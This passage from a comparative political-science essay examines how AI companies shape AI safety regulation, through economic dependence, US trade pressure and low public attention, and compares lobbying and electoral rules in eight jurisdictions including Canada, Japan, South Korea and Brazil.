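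The evidence for independent funding is much better, although it comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants, in which about half got auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a common pool and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the funding alone. It is also easier to re-measure a chimney's emissions than to check a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. Even so, the experiment is a strong argument against letting AI developers choose and pay their evaluators,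 as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would.

Publishing reasons seems to do less to change officials' minds than to let others check their decisions. Love's results show that an agency can answer every comment without changing anything. But people could trace how discrimination lost its place in the EU's code only because the AI Office published the drafts, and nobody can do the same for the American framework.

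The evidence for giving seats to non-industry experts is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* shows that universities and civil society groups would bring more published evidence, but the EU's standards committees show that a seat without paid time for drafting may be of little use. No study has compared AI rules written with and without such experts. The choice of officials may matter as much as the choice of advisers. In Tai's mathematical model, an agency whose policy preferences differ from those of elected leaders can sometimes get a company to produce better information than the leaders could, which limits the capture of politicians. One possible reason is that the company has to work harder to convince a sceptical agency.

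The most direct way to address selective reporting of safety tests would be for a regulator to require developers to register each test before running it and report every result, much as many countries require of drug trials. The regulator would still depend on developers to think of the right tests, so it would also need some staff who could run their own.

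## Economic dependence, foreign pressure and public attention

Britain's electoral system and lobbying law have not changed since 2024, but its plans for AI have changed several times. Labour promised binding rules, delayed them, sought powers to inspect foreign developers and then put an international agreement ahead of a British bill. Unchanged institutions can explain why a few ministers were able to change course, but not why they wanted to. Perhaps the government depends on the companies economically, fears the United States or thinks that few voters are watching. Any of these could make a country give way to the industry even if its institutions were the same as its neighbours'.

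| Explanation | Why companies get what they want | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Economic dependence | The government needs their investment, computing capacity or models | Concessions without much lobbying, larger where the country has more to lose |
| Foreign pressure | Their home government threatens other countries | Concessions soon after threats, mostly on rules that cost American companies a lot |
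| Public attention | Few voters follow the issue | The same companies winning on obscure issues and losing on prominent ones in the same country |

If institutions mattered most, policy would instead differ between countries with different rules, and change after the rules did.

### Governments that need the companies

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position" of business. In a market economy, companies decide where to build and how many people to hire. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government can't order companies to invest, so it has to make investing attractive. Officials therefore look after business even when no lobbyist asks them to. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because it punishes reform automatically. A company that expects a new law to cut its profits will invest less,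 whether or not it wants to punish the government. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the Social Democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a car factory.

A minister may drop a testing bill before any company has complained, because of what companies might do. Meeting records and lobbying totals would not show this kind of influence. It would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because no company intended the result, though the public could lose as much as it would from capture.

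Companies can depend on governments too. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) discusses research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland and Hungary, which both built their growth on foreign investment. Irish governments have had to consider the demands of American technology companies, but those companies rely on Ireland's tax rules and its support in EU negotiations. Hungary courted German carmakers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. Dependence seems to protect the companies that a country's growth relies on, not business in general. Lindblom also thought a government could offset strict regulation with financial favours. Britain could, for example, pair a testing law with faster grid connections for data centres.

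Britain's 2025 agreements offer a chance to test the theory. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers possible OpenAI investment in data-centre zones, the use of its models in public services, and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The same document therefore covers both OpenAI's possible role as an investor and supplier and the examination of its models. The memorandum is voluntary and contains no promise about legislation.

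That September the British and American governments signed a wider technology agreement. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* includes a shared aim of "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape how British regulation develops. But it creates no legal obligations, and a government could call almost any AI law pro-innovation. According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal. That is about 1% of Britain's annual national income.

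Ministers had already delayed the AI bill in early 2025, before either agreement, so the agreements can't have caused the delay, although the hope of them may have. The deal stalled within months over trade disputes, and companies have since abandoned some of their pledges, so by 2026 ministers had less of the £31 billion to protect. The government became tougher that autumn, when it sought its inspection power, though there was still no AI bill. This fits the theory that ministers had held back to protect the investment, but a new prime minister and several AI incidents could also explain it.

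On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His remarks are direct evidence that dependence affects what a minister is willing to propose, though he may have had other reasons he didn't mention.

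How realistic the fear is depends on what a company would gain by leaving. Suppose a developer makes £300 million a year in Britain and a testing duty would cost it £10 million. Leaving would cost 30 times as much as complying, so it would make sense only as a warning to other countries. Developers already run similar tests to meet the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling their models there. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024, but it complained mainly about data protection.

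Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. This is easier to believe, because a developer loses almost nothing by making the institute wait. The access is valuable, since the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But Parliament could protect this access by requiring it for any model sold in Britain, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for such sales. Avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee access. Britain had no AI law when Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

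### Threats from Washington

Companies can also ask their own government to press other countries. In February 2025 President Trump warned in a memorandum that the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American companies and respond with tariffs. Many of the disputes that followed concerned digital services taxes. Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users.

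| Government | American pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over a digital services tax | It dropped the tax two days later |
| South Korea | Negotiators objected to planned rules for online platforms | It promised in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies |
| EU | Trump threatened tariffs over digital laws in August 2025, and officials threatened European firms, including Mistral, that December | It kept its main digital laws and fined Google and X |
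| United Kingdom | Trump threatened a "big tariff" in April 2026 and 100% tariffs in June | It offered to discuss its tax but kept it |

*The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026) describes both threats against Britain. By August, after American warnings that the 100% tariff was "not a bluff", the government was signalling that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites reporting that ministers wanted to keep the tax until a global solution replaced it. They had resisted the same demand before, when Trump's first administration threatened retaliation over the tax in 2020.

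Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, conceded fastest. The EU, whose market is much larger, conceded least. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what foreign pressure would produce, and it has little to do with how these places elect their legislators. Canada's concessions also didn't bring a lasting settlement. Trump broke off talks again that October, this time over a television advertisement.

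None of these disputes was about AI safety legislation, so their effect on it can only be inferred. Britain's digital tax raises roughly £800 million a year, far more than a testing duty would cost, and a president has less reason to start a trade dispute over a small cost. The dispute over Britain's online safety rules is a closer parallel, because those rules also govern how American products must behave. Kirkwood reports that this dispute was still delaying the technology deal in October 2026.

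It is also hard to say how much of the pressure comes from companies. Meta said in 2025 that it would take its complaints about Europe to Trump, but his administration has its own reasons to dislike foreign taxes on American companies. To show industry influence, a researcher would need dated requests from companies and evidence that the administration acted on them rather than on its own preferences.

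If companies do use the American government to influence other countries' laws, American institutions affect policy even in countries with very different ones. Canadian law bars companies from giving money to Canadian parties, but an American company can spend without limit on American elections and lobby the officials who threaten Canada. Comparing the two countries' laws would then understate how much election money affects Canadian policy, because some of that money is spent in the United States.

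### When voters are not watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best on issues that voters ignore. He calls this quiet politics. The book's main finding, stated in its final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue. Voters can follow only a few issues, and politicians worry about voters only on those. On the rest, politicians defer to people who seem to understand the subject, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to this deference and to skilled lobbying, not to campaign donations.

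His main evidence comes from the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which decide whether an investor can buy a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters care about these rules. The four countries ended up with different rules, but according to the review *Quiet politics* (2011), business leaders in each country generally got the ones they preferred, whatever elected officials and parties wanted. The book contrasts this with executive pay, which angers voters.

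Swiss referendums suggest that public attention makes it possible to defeat business but doesn't guarantee defeat. In his 2021 article, Culpepper describes how a united business lobby lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. The lobby won a vote on an inheritance tax by persuading the press and the public that the tax would put small firms out of business.

The theory is hard to test because one can always call an issue quiet after business wins and noisy after it loses. A fair test needs a measure of attention from before the decision, such as newspaper coverage. Culpepper thinks some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, are nearly always prominent, while other researchers stress that politicians, journalists and campaigners decide what becomes prominent. Because attention can change, companies have a reason to keep a subject technical, and campaigners have a reason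 to find a striking example.

The American moratorium on state AI laws fits Culpepper's theory well. It passed the House almost unnoticed and failed in the Senate after weeks of publicity. But the two chambers have different rules, so attention wasn't the only difference between the votes. Culpepper also warned that expert committees favour business on subjects that get little public attention, which is a reason to worry about the technical standards that determine much of what the EU's AI Act requires.

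### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters took the side opposed to data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects but did not vote directly on a data centre. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power and others banned them altogether. In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

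The result of 40 out of 41 overstates how unpopular data centres are in general, because places that welcomed them had little reason to hold a vote. Some of the measures were also only advisory. But the NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community, so opposition extended beyond the towns that held votes.

Spending did not prevent the industry's losses. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a group linked to Leading the Future spent heavily in Ohio. The AI super PACs had already retreated from most contested races. Under the same campaign-finance rules, the same companies had done much better with governors on the text of safety bills. Culpepper's theory can explain that difference, since far more people will notice a building, a water shortage or a higher electricity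 bill than a change to an audit clause.

Public attention affected politicians as well as ballot measures. In Texas, which has no statewide citizens' initiative, Republican governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator six weeks before the election to halt data-centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. Other factors may have decided the race, since Democrats did well across the country that night, but Abbott's order shows that he took the issue seriously before the vote.

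These votes are weaker evidence about AI safety legislation, because a person who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on whether its owner should test AI models. Many voters objected to electricity prices and to tax breaks when they thought the money should have gone to schools. In the same exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two.

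### The ballot measure as an institution

The votes also depended on a formal institution, the ballot measure. In Maine, the legislature passed a moratorium on data centres and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that follows state politics, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures, and that 23 states let citizens propose them. A measure bypasses committee chairs, party leaders and the governor. Voters also decide on one subject at a time, so a party can't hide the question among many others. Voters can't force a national referendum on AI in Britain or on a federal law in the United States.

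Once citizens have begun collecting signatures for a measure, companies usually can't lobby a committee to soften its wording, as they did with California's SB 1047. They have to challenge the measure in court or persuade voters to reject all of it.

But getting a measure onto the ballot takes organisation. Campaigners who wanted a statewide ban on large data centres in Ohio needed about 413,000 valid signatures from at least half the state's counties, according to OSU Farm Office (2026). At $10 a signature, paid collectors would cost about $4 million. A large AI company could afford that far more easily than most campaign groups, for whom it would be out of reach. Local measures need far fewer signatures, which helps explain why opponents of data centres had so much success in small towns.

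Companies can also use ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California measure that let them keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. Voters approved it, and the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote. An AI developer could similarly propose a mild safety law that would be very hard to strengthen. OpenAI proposed a California measure on children's use of chatbots, then merged it in January 2026 with a rival proposal from the child-safety group Common Sense Media.

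Access to a ballot measure and public interest in its subject are therefore separate factors. A company-sponsored measure on an obscure subject might pass because most voters see only the company's advertisements, while an initiative against a hated project needs little advertising. The November results came from towns where both factors favoured opponents of data centres, so they can't show how much each contributed. Comparing similar towns in states with and without local initiatives would help separate their effects.

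### Wide support, few laws

Public support for regulation is not enough to produce strict AI laws. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries agreed strongly that AI requires regulation, with the highest agreement in China, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States have no national law on frontier AI, while Germany, where agreement was somewhat lower, is under the EU's AI Act. Seven countries are too few to establish causation, but differences in public support clearly don't explain that contrast.

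The survey also showed each respondent nine pairs of hypothetical proposals on AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, and the gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large.

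Those 12 points understate the preference somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. If *p* is the share of people who chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.61. About six in ten people chose safety in a direct contest. That is a clear majority but not an overwhelming one, and choosing a proposal in a survey costs nothing. The survey also didn't ask about catastrophic risks from advanced models, so it is only indirect evidence of support for AI safety legislation.

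Politicians care about how many people would change their vote. Suppose 75% of voters want an AI law. A party that refuses to pass it loses less than one percentage point if one in a hundred of those voters would abandon it, and 15 points if one in five would. The survey doesn't show which case is closer to reality. The November 2026 elections suggest that, at least in parts of the United States, the issue of data centres had moved towards the second.

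British public opinion makes it somewhat easier for the government to wait. British respondents preferred international to national regulation, while American respondents had no clear preference. Andy Burnham wants to pursue international regulation through the G20, and voters who want AI regulated could support his plan without knowing that an agreement may take years.

Reynolds rejected a British AI law after a week in which the prime minister, the head of MI6 and even the King had drawn attention to the dangers of AI. This suggests that attention alone is not enough to produce a law. Perhaps speeches by officials frighten a minister less than angry voters do, or perhaps he feared losing access to the models more than he feared the voters. His own explanation supports the second reading.

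Public support is also less specific than legislation. Voters could force a government to pass an AI law without ever learning who pays the auditors or how long a company may wait before reporting an incident, and companies would still be negotiating those clauses after the public had stopped paying attention. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the kinds of people who usually draft laws, cared less about safety relative to innovation than other respondents did.

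## Five more democracies compared

Most research on lobbying over AI law concerns Washington, Brussels and London. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Brazil have worked on AI laws since 2022 under quite different political rules. If institutions affect how much AI companies influence a government, these five should differ in roughly predictable ways. Canada bans company donations and makes companies' own staff register as lobbyists, so its government should be harder to influence than Australia's. Brazilian deputies compete for votes with members of their own party, so companies should find it easier to win them over individually. In Japan and South Korea, party leaders control nominations, so the law should depend mostly on what those leaders want.

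### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both have parliamentary government and elect their lower house from single-member districts, where each party usually puts up one candidate. Party discipline is strong in both. A Canadian party leader can refuse to let someone run under the party's name, and Australian Labor members who vote against the party risk expulsion. Each country also has a second chamber that can reject a bill. Canada's appointed Senate almost never does, but Australia's does so more often because voters elect it by proportional representation and the government seldom has a majority there.

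Their lobbying laws are much less alike. Canadian companies must register their own lobbyists and file monthly reports of their meetings with senior officials, and former ministers must wait five years before lobbying. Australia's federal register comes from a government code of conduct, not a statute, and covers only lobbyists who work for paying clients. Former ministers there must wait 18 months. Canada also bans company donations to parties and candidates, whereas Australia had no federal cap on them until Parliament passed one in 2025, and that cap had not taken effect when the government decided what to do about AI.

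The Liberal government introduced Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define "high-impact" later. The government held no public consultation on the act beforehand. It later said officials had held about 300 meetings on the bill. Andrew Clement, a professor at the University of Toronto, reviewed the list and found that most of the meetings were with businesses and very few with civil society groups. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose models.

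A committee was still reviewing Bill C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. This ended the session, so the bill lapsed. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would not bring the bill back in its old form.

Australia consulted more openly. It published a discussion paper in 2023, appointed an expert group, and in September 2024 proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and the most capable general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and outside checks on compliance. Several hundred organisations and individuals sent comments. The proposal never became a bill. Ed Husic, the minister behind it, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election because of a contest between Labor factions. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended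 pausing the guardrails until the government had checked what existing law covered. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan and said it would rely on existing law and set up an AI safety institute.

Canada has stricter lobbying rules than Australia and bans company donations, but it still did not pass its AI act. Both differences should have made Canada less vulnerable to industry influence, so its failure is some evidence against the idea that either rule reduces that influence. If Canada had passed its act and Australia had not, the comparison could not have shown which rule was responsible.

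The Canadian case counts only somewhat as evidence because other things differed too. The Liberals had no majority and needed another party's votes in committee. Much of the delay came from disputes over the privacy half of the bill. Many civil society groups also wanted the AI part withdrawn and rewritten, so its death was not clearly a victory for industry. President Trump took office two weeks after the bill died, so he cannot have caused its death, though his threats may help explain why nobody revived it.

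The Australian government chose to drop the guardrails after industry groups had asked it to rely on existing law. That looks more like industry influence, but the Productivity Commission's advice was also reason enough for a cautious government. A researcher could use the Canadian register to list which companies met which officials while C-27 was in Parliament. The evidence is thinnest for Australia, where influence seems more likely, because companies' in-house lobbyists there don't have to report their meetings and federal ministers don't publish their diaries.

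### Japan before and after 1994

Until 1994 Japanese voters chose one candidate in districts that mostly had three to five seats. A party that wanted a majority had to run several candidates in each district, who competed with one another for votes. Carey and Shugart's index ranks this system near the top for the value of a candidate's personal reputation. Members of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed for nearly all the post-war period, built personal support clubs, specialised in policy areas that mattered to particular industries, and raised large sums to pay for this work.

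A 1994 reform replaced these districts with single-member districts and seats filled from party lists. The lower house now has 289 district members and 176 from lists. A candidate doesn't have much chance without the party's endorsement, and leaders have used their power to withhold it. In 2005, 37 LDP members of the lower house voted against Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's plan to privatise the post office. He called an election, denied them the party's endorsement and ran other candidates against them.

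In *Who Lobbies Whom?* (2009), the political scientists Megumi Naoi and Ellis Krauss used surveys of Japanese interest groups from before and after the reform to study its effect on lobbying. They found that groups run from a national headquarters turned more towards party leaders, while groups with strong local organisations had more reason to keep working through individual legislators.

This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the same groups faced the same bureaucracy and much the same economy before and after the change. It still can't isolate the effect of the ballot change. The 1994 package also introduced public subsidies for parties and tightened donation rules, the LDP had briefly lost power the year before, and a 2001 reorganisation strengthened the prime minister's office. The surveys also record only whom groups approached, so they don't show whether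 the groups got what they wanted.

AI developers are highly centralised, with no branches in rural prefectures and few voters to offer, so in Japan one would expect them to concentrate on party leaders and ministries. Japanese law lets companies give money to parties, up to a cap that depends on company size, but not to individual politicians. Japan has no lobbying law, so the public learns about developers' meetings with politicians and officials only if someone chooses to disclose them.

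In February 2024 an LDP project team drafted an outline of a law that would have made developers of the largest models take safety measures and report to the government, with penalties for those that refused. The government then set up a study group of academics, lawyers and industry representatives, which questioned companies and published a draft report for comment at the end of the year. The draft concluded that the government should rely first on existing laws and voluntary measures.

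The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and which has been fully in force since September 2025, followed that advice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. It is hardly AI safety legislation, because it does not require any company to test, report on or withhold a model.

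Large developers would have welcomed that result, but the government had its own reasons. Officials worried that Japanese firms were using AI less than their foreign competitors, and they wanted to attract investment. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what companies told the LDP team and the study group between February and December 2024, when the duties disappeared. Parliament can't have been the obstacle, because the government passed the act in 2025 with opposition votes despite having no majority in the lower house.

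### South Korea's broad law and small fines

South Korea bans companies from donating to parties or candidates, and a person may give one legislator at most 5 million won a year, about $3,500. The country has no lobbying register, partly because the law treats much paid lobbying as a crime, though companies' own staff still talk to officials. Its parliament, the National Assembly, has one chamber. Voters elect 254 of the 300 members from single-member districts and the rest from closed party lists, and party leaders have great influence over who runs. The president can veto bills, and the Assembly can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes.

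The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 separate bills, by 260 votes to one on 26 December 2024. Three weeks earlier President Yoon Suk Yeol had tried to impose martial law, and the Assembly had since impeached him. Both main parties supported the law even during this crisis, so its passage did not depend much on fine differences in procedure.

The act has applied since 22 January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring must manage its risks, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model €15 million or more. The government promised not to impose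 fines for at least the first year.

Korean companies had pressed for more time, and start-ups said they were not ready. Civil society groups complained that the act banned no uses of AI and gave few rights to the people it affected. The government set the computing threshold by decree and announced the grace period itself, so neither went back to the Assembly for a vote. By then two people from industry had joined the government. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had led LG's AI research, became science minister in 2025, and Ha Jung-woo of the internet company Naver became the president's senior adviser on AI. For three years after leaving office, senior officials in South Korea need approval to join companies in their field, but the rule doesn't cover moves from industry into government.

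Nothing shows that either man softened the act, and companies were asking for a delay before the two men took office. Ministers may also have thought a grace period sensible for a new law. But the case fits a pattern from the EU and California, in which companies fail to prevent a law and then have more success influencing its thresholds, dates and penalties. A ban on company donations gives no protection at that stage, because the officials who write decrees don't run for office.

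### Brazil's two chambers

Brazil allows an unusually good comparison because its two chambers represent the same places. Each state and the federal district elects three senators, and the candidates with the most votes win. The same voters also elect between 8 and 70 members of the Chamber of Deputies from open lists, where a candidate competes with dozens of party colleagues. Both systems reward a personal reputation, but candidates for the Chamber face much more pressure to stand out within their party. If open lists expose legislators to industry influence, the Chamber's version of an AI law should be weaker than the Senate's.

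Brazil's Supreme Court ended company donations in 2015, and public money now pays for most campaign costs. No law regulates lobbying of Congress. There are many parties, and they are rather loose, though their leaders have a lot of control over the agenda. A bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, and overriding a veto takes an absolute majority of each chamber.

Brazil, the first comparison, supports the prediction. In September 2021 the Chamber passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020, by a huge majority. Senator Eduardo Gomes's later report for the Senate describes it as ten articles of foundations, principles and guidelines. Critics thought it suited the large technology companies, according to an article on the regional news site RedeGN. The Senate set it aside. A commission of jurists drafted a new text, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023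 as Bill 2338. The new bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some and imposes duties on others.

But the two texts also differ in age and authorship. The Chamber voted more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any country had a binding AI law to copy. By the time the jurists finished the Senate's version, the EU's draft AI Act was well advanced. The jurists were appointed and didn't need anybody's votes. RedeGN adds that the commission never explained why it started again, and suggests the reason may have been rivalry between the chambers or growing hostility to the technology companies.

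The Senate also made concessions. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology firms and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), along with resistance from the right, for the committee's earlier failure to vote on the bill. Senators proposed 198 amendments and withdrew four. The transcript of the committee's final meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), lists what Gomes, who was steering the bill, did with each. He accepted 27 in full and 57 in part, and rejected the other 110. The table shows the main amendments that would have helped companies.

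| What senators proposed | What Gomes did |
|---|---|
| Take internet platforms' algorithms off the high-risk list | Accepted |
| Reduce the duties to assess a system's risks | Accepted in part, and a preliminary assessment became optional |
| Drop risks to democracy and accurate information as grounds for calling a system high-risk | Accepted |
| Narrow the duties on general-purpose and generative models | Rejected |
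| Restrict how systems come to count as high-risk | Rejected, but regulators must justify additions to the list |
| Create free-trade zones for AI data centres | Rejected, to protect Brazilian equipment makers |

The first change mattered most to Google, Meta, TikTok and X, because it removed the systems that recommend and rank content on their platforms. 1619 Education's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) reports that people working in or around the Senate considered it common knowledge that technology companies wrote amendments for senators. Its reporters couldn't check this because the Senate refused to release the visitor lists for the committee's last sessions. The Senate said the names were personal data, although the Chamber answers such requests.

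Gomes gave freedom of expression as his reason, and right-wing senators had long feared that the clause would lead to censorship. That fear may be sincere, and the platforms probably got help from senators who already agreed with them. This would count as industry influence if the companies supplied the wording. The companies did worse on the duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to AI safety. Data Privacy Brasil (2024), a digital-rights organisation, backed the text of 28 November but warned that traditional industry and the technology companies were both trying to dilute it. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

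A special committee of the Chamber then held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) analysed them in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Excluding the first hearing, which only set the work plan, 33.1% of the speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the scientific community. The shares varied widely by subject. Companies and civil society had equal shares at the first hearing on definitions and models of regulation. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from companies and none from civil society, which was also absent from both hearings on infrastructure. The researchers did not check whether any of the groups that spoke for civil society had corporate backing.

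In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the deputy in charge, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July Congress had put the vote off until after October's elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

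Ribeiro's record gives the strongest grounds for suspecting capture. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that in June he asked Congress to give priority to tax incentives for data centres, though he declined to put them in the AI bill. He had also been in charge of the incentive bill, which was originally estimated to cost R$7.2 billion in lost tax over three years. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) adds that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and favoured looser duties on AI. It also relays claims that he was working behind the scenes to weaken a bill giving the competition authority more power over digital platforms, and quotes a campaigner who found it hard not to suspect that he was serving the industry's interests.

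Some of that suspicion rests on ordinary conduct. The government itself proposed the data-centre incentives, and a legislator writing an AI law has good reason to visit AI companies. The claims about the platform bill came from unnamed people. The Chamber passed that bill within about a week, as Correio do Povo's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais* reported, and sent it to the Senate. Deputies elected from open lists can evidently vote for a law that large technology companies dislike, though the vote doesn't show what the companies had already got removed.

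The technology companies' lobbying in Brazil fits a system with many independent legislators. Agência Pública, an investigative news organisation, found that in an earlier fight over a platform bill they made hundreds of visits to deputies and senators, paid for social events and hired former president Michel Temer. On the AI bill, however, Motta and Ribeiro made the decisions that mattered in the Chamber. Motta chose when it would vote, and Ribeiro wrote the report. Although open lists affect what deputies want, a few people decide what they get to vote on, much as ministers do in Britain.

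The Chamber has not yet produced its own version of Bill 2338, which will be the real test of the theory. Because the bill started in the Senate, any Chamber amendments will go back there for a final decision. Companies could therefore gain more by delaying the bill in the Chamber than by winning changes that the Senate might reverse.

### Eight jurisdictions and four features

The table below adds the United States, the EU and Britain. It codes each feature by a fixed rule, using the law in force when the government or legislature last decided what to do about AI.

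- Voters choose among candidates: "yes" if voters for the lower house, or for the European Parliament, can choose among candidates of the same party, in a primary or in the election itself.
- Extra consents: the number of bodies beyond that chamber whose refusal a simple majority there cannot override.
- Company money: "open" if companies may give unlimited sums to parties, or to outside groups that may spend without limit on elections; "capped" if they may give parties only limited sums; and "banned" if they may give parties nothing and the law also limits or forbids election spending by outside groups.
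- Register: "yes" if lobbyists who work directly for a company have to register, or must do so to get certain meetings.
- Binding duties: "yes" if national or EU law in force in early December 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess or reduce serious risks.

| Jurisdiction | Voters choose among candidates | Extra consents | Company money | Register | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
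| United States | Yes | 2 | Open | Yes | No |
| European Union | In some countries | 1 | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | 0 | Open | No | No |
| Canada | No | 1 | Banned | Yes | No |
| Australia | No | 1 | Open | No | No |
| Japan | No | 1 | Capped | No | No |
| South Korea | No | 1 | Banned | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | 2 | Banned | No | No |

Consistent with the theory, the two countries where voters choose among a party's candidates, the United States and Brazil, have no binding national duties. But six of the eight jurisdictions have none, so this is weak evidence. If two of the eight got such a law at random, the chance that neither would be the United States or Brazil is 15/28, about 54%. Britain also has no such law, although it has the fewest extra consents, which fits poorly with any simple claim about veto points.

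The outcome column also depends on which laws count. If it included state laws and required fines of at least $1 million, South Korea would drop out because its fines are tiny, and the United States would come in because of California's SB 53. The two "yes" cases would then be the United States and the EU, which are also two of the three jurisdictions that make companies' own lobbyists register. That match would be weak evidence that lobbying registers lead to safety laws, because both "yes" cases would fall among those three by chance about 11% of the time. With four unrelated features that each occur in three jurisdictions, at least one would match the laws that well about 36% of the time.

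Regression can't make up for the small number of cases. Estimating the effects of the four features takes six numbers, because company money has three categories and every regression needs a baseline. With eight cases, that leaves two degrees of freedom, the spare observations used to check how well a model fits. Adding economic dependence, foreign pressure and public attention would make nine numbers. Infinitely many combinations of effects would then fit all eight cases perfectly, including some in which institutions have no effect. Even the six-number regression needs a single value for each feature in each case, and the EU doesn't have one for two of the features.

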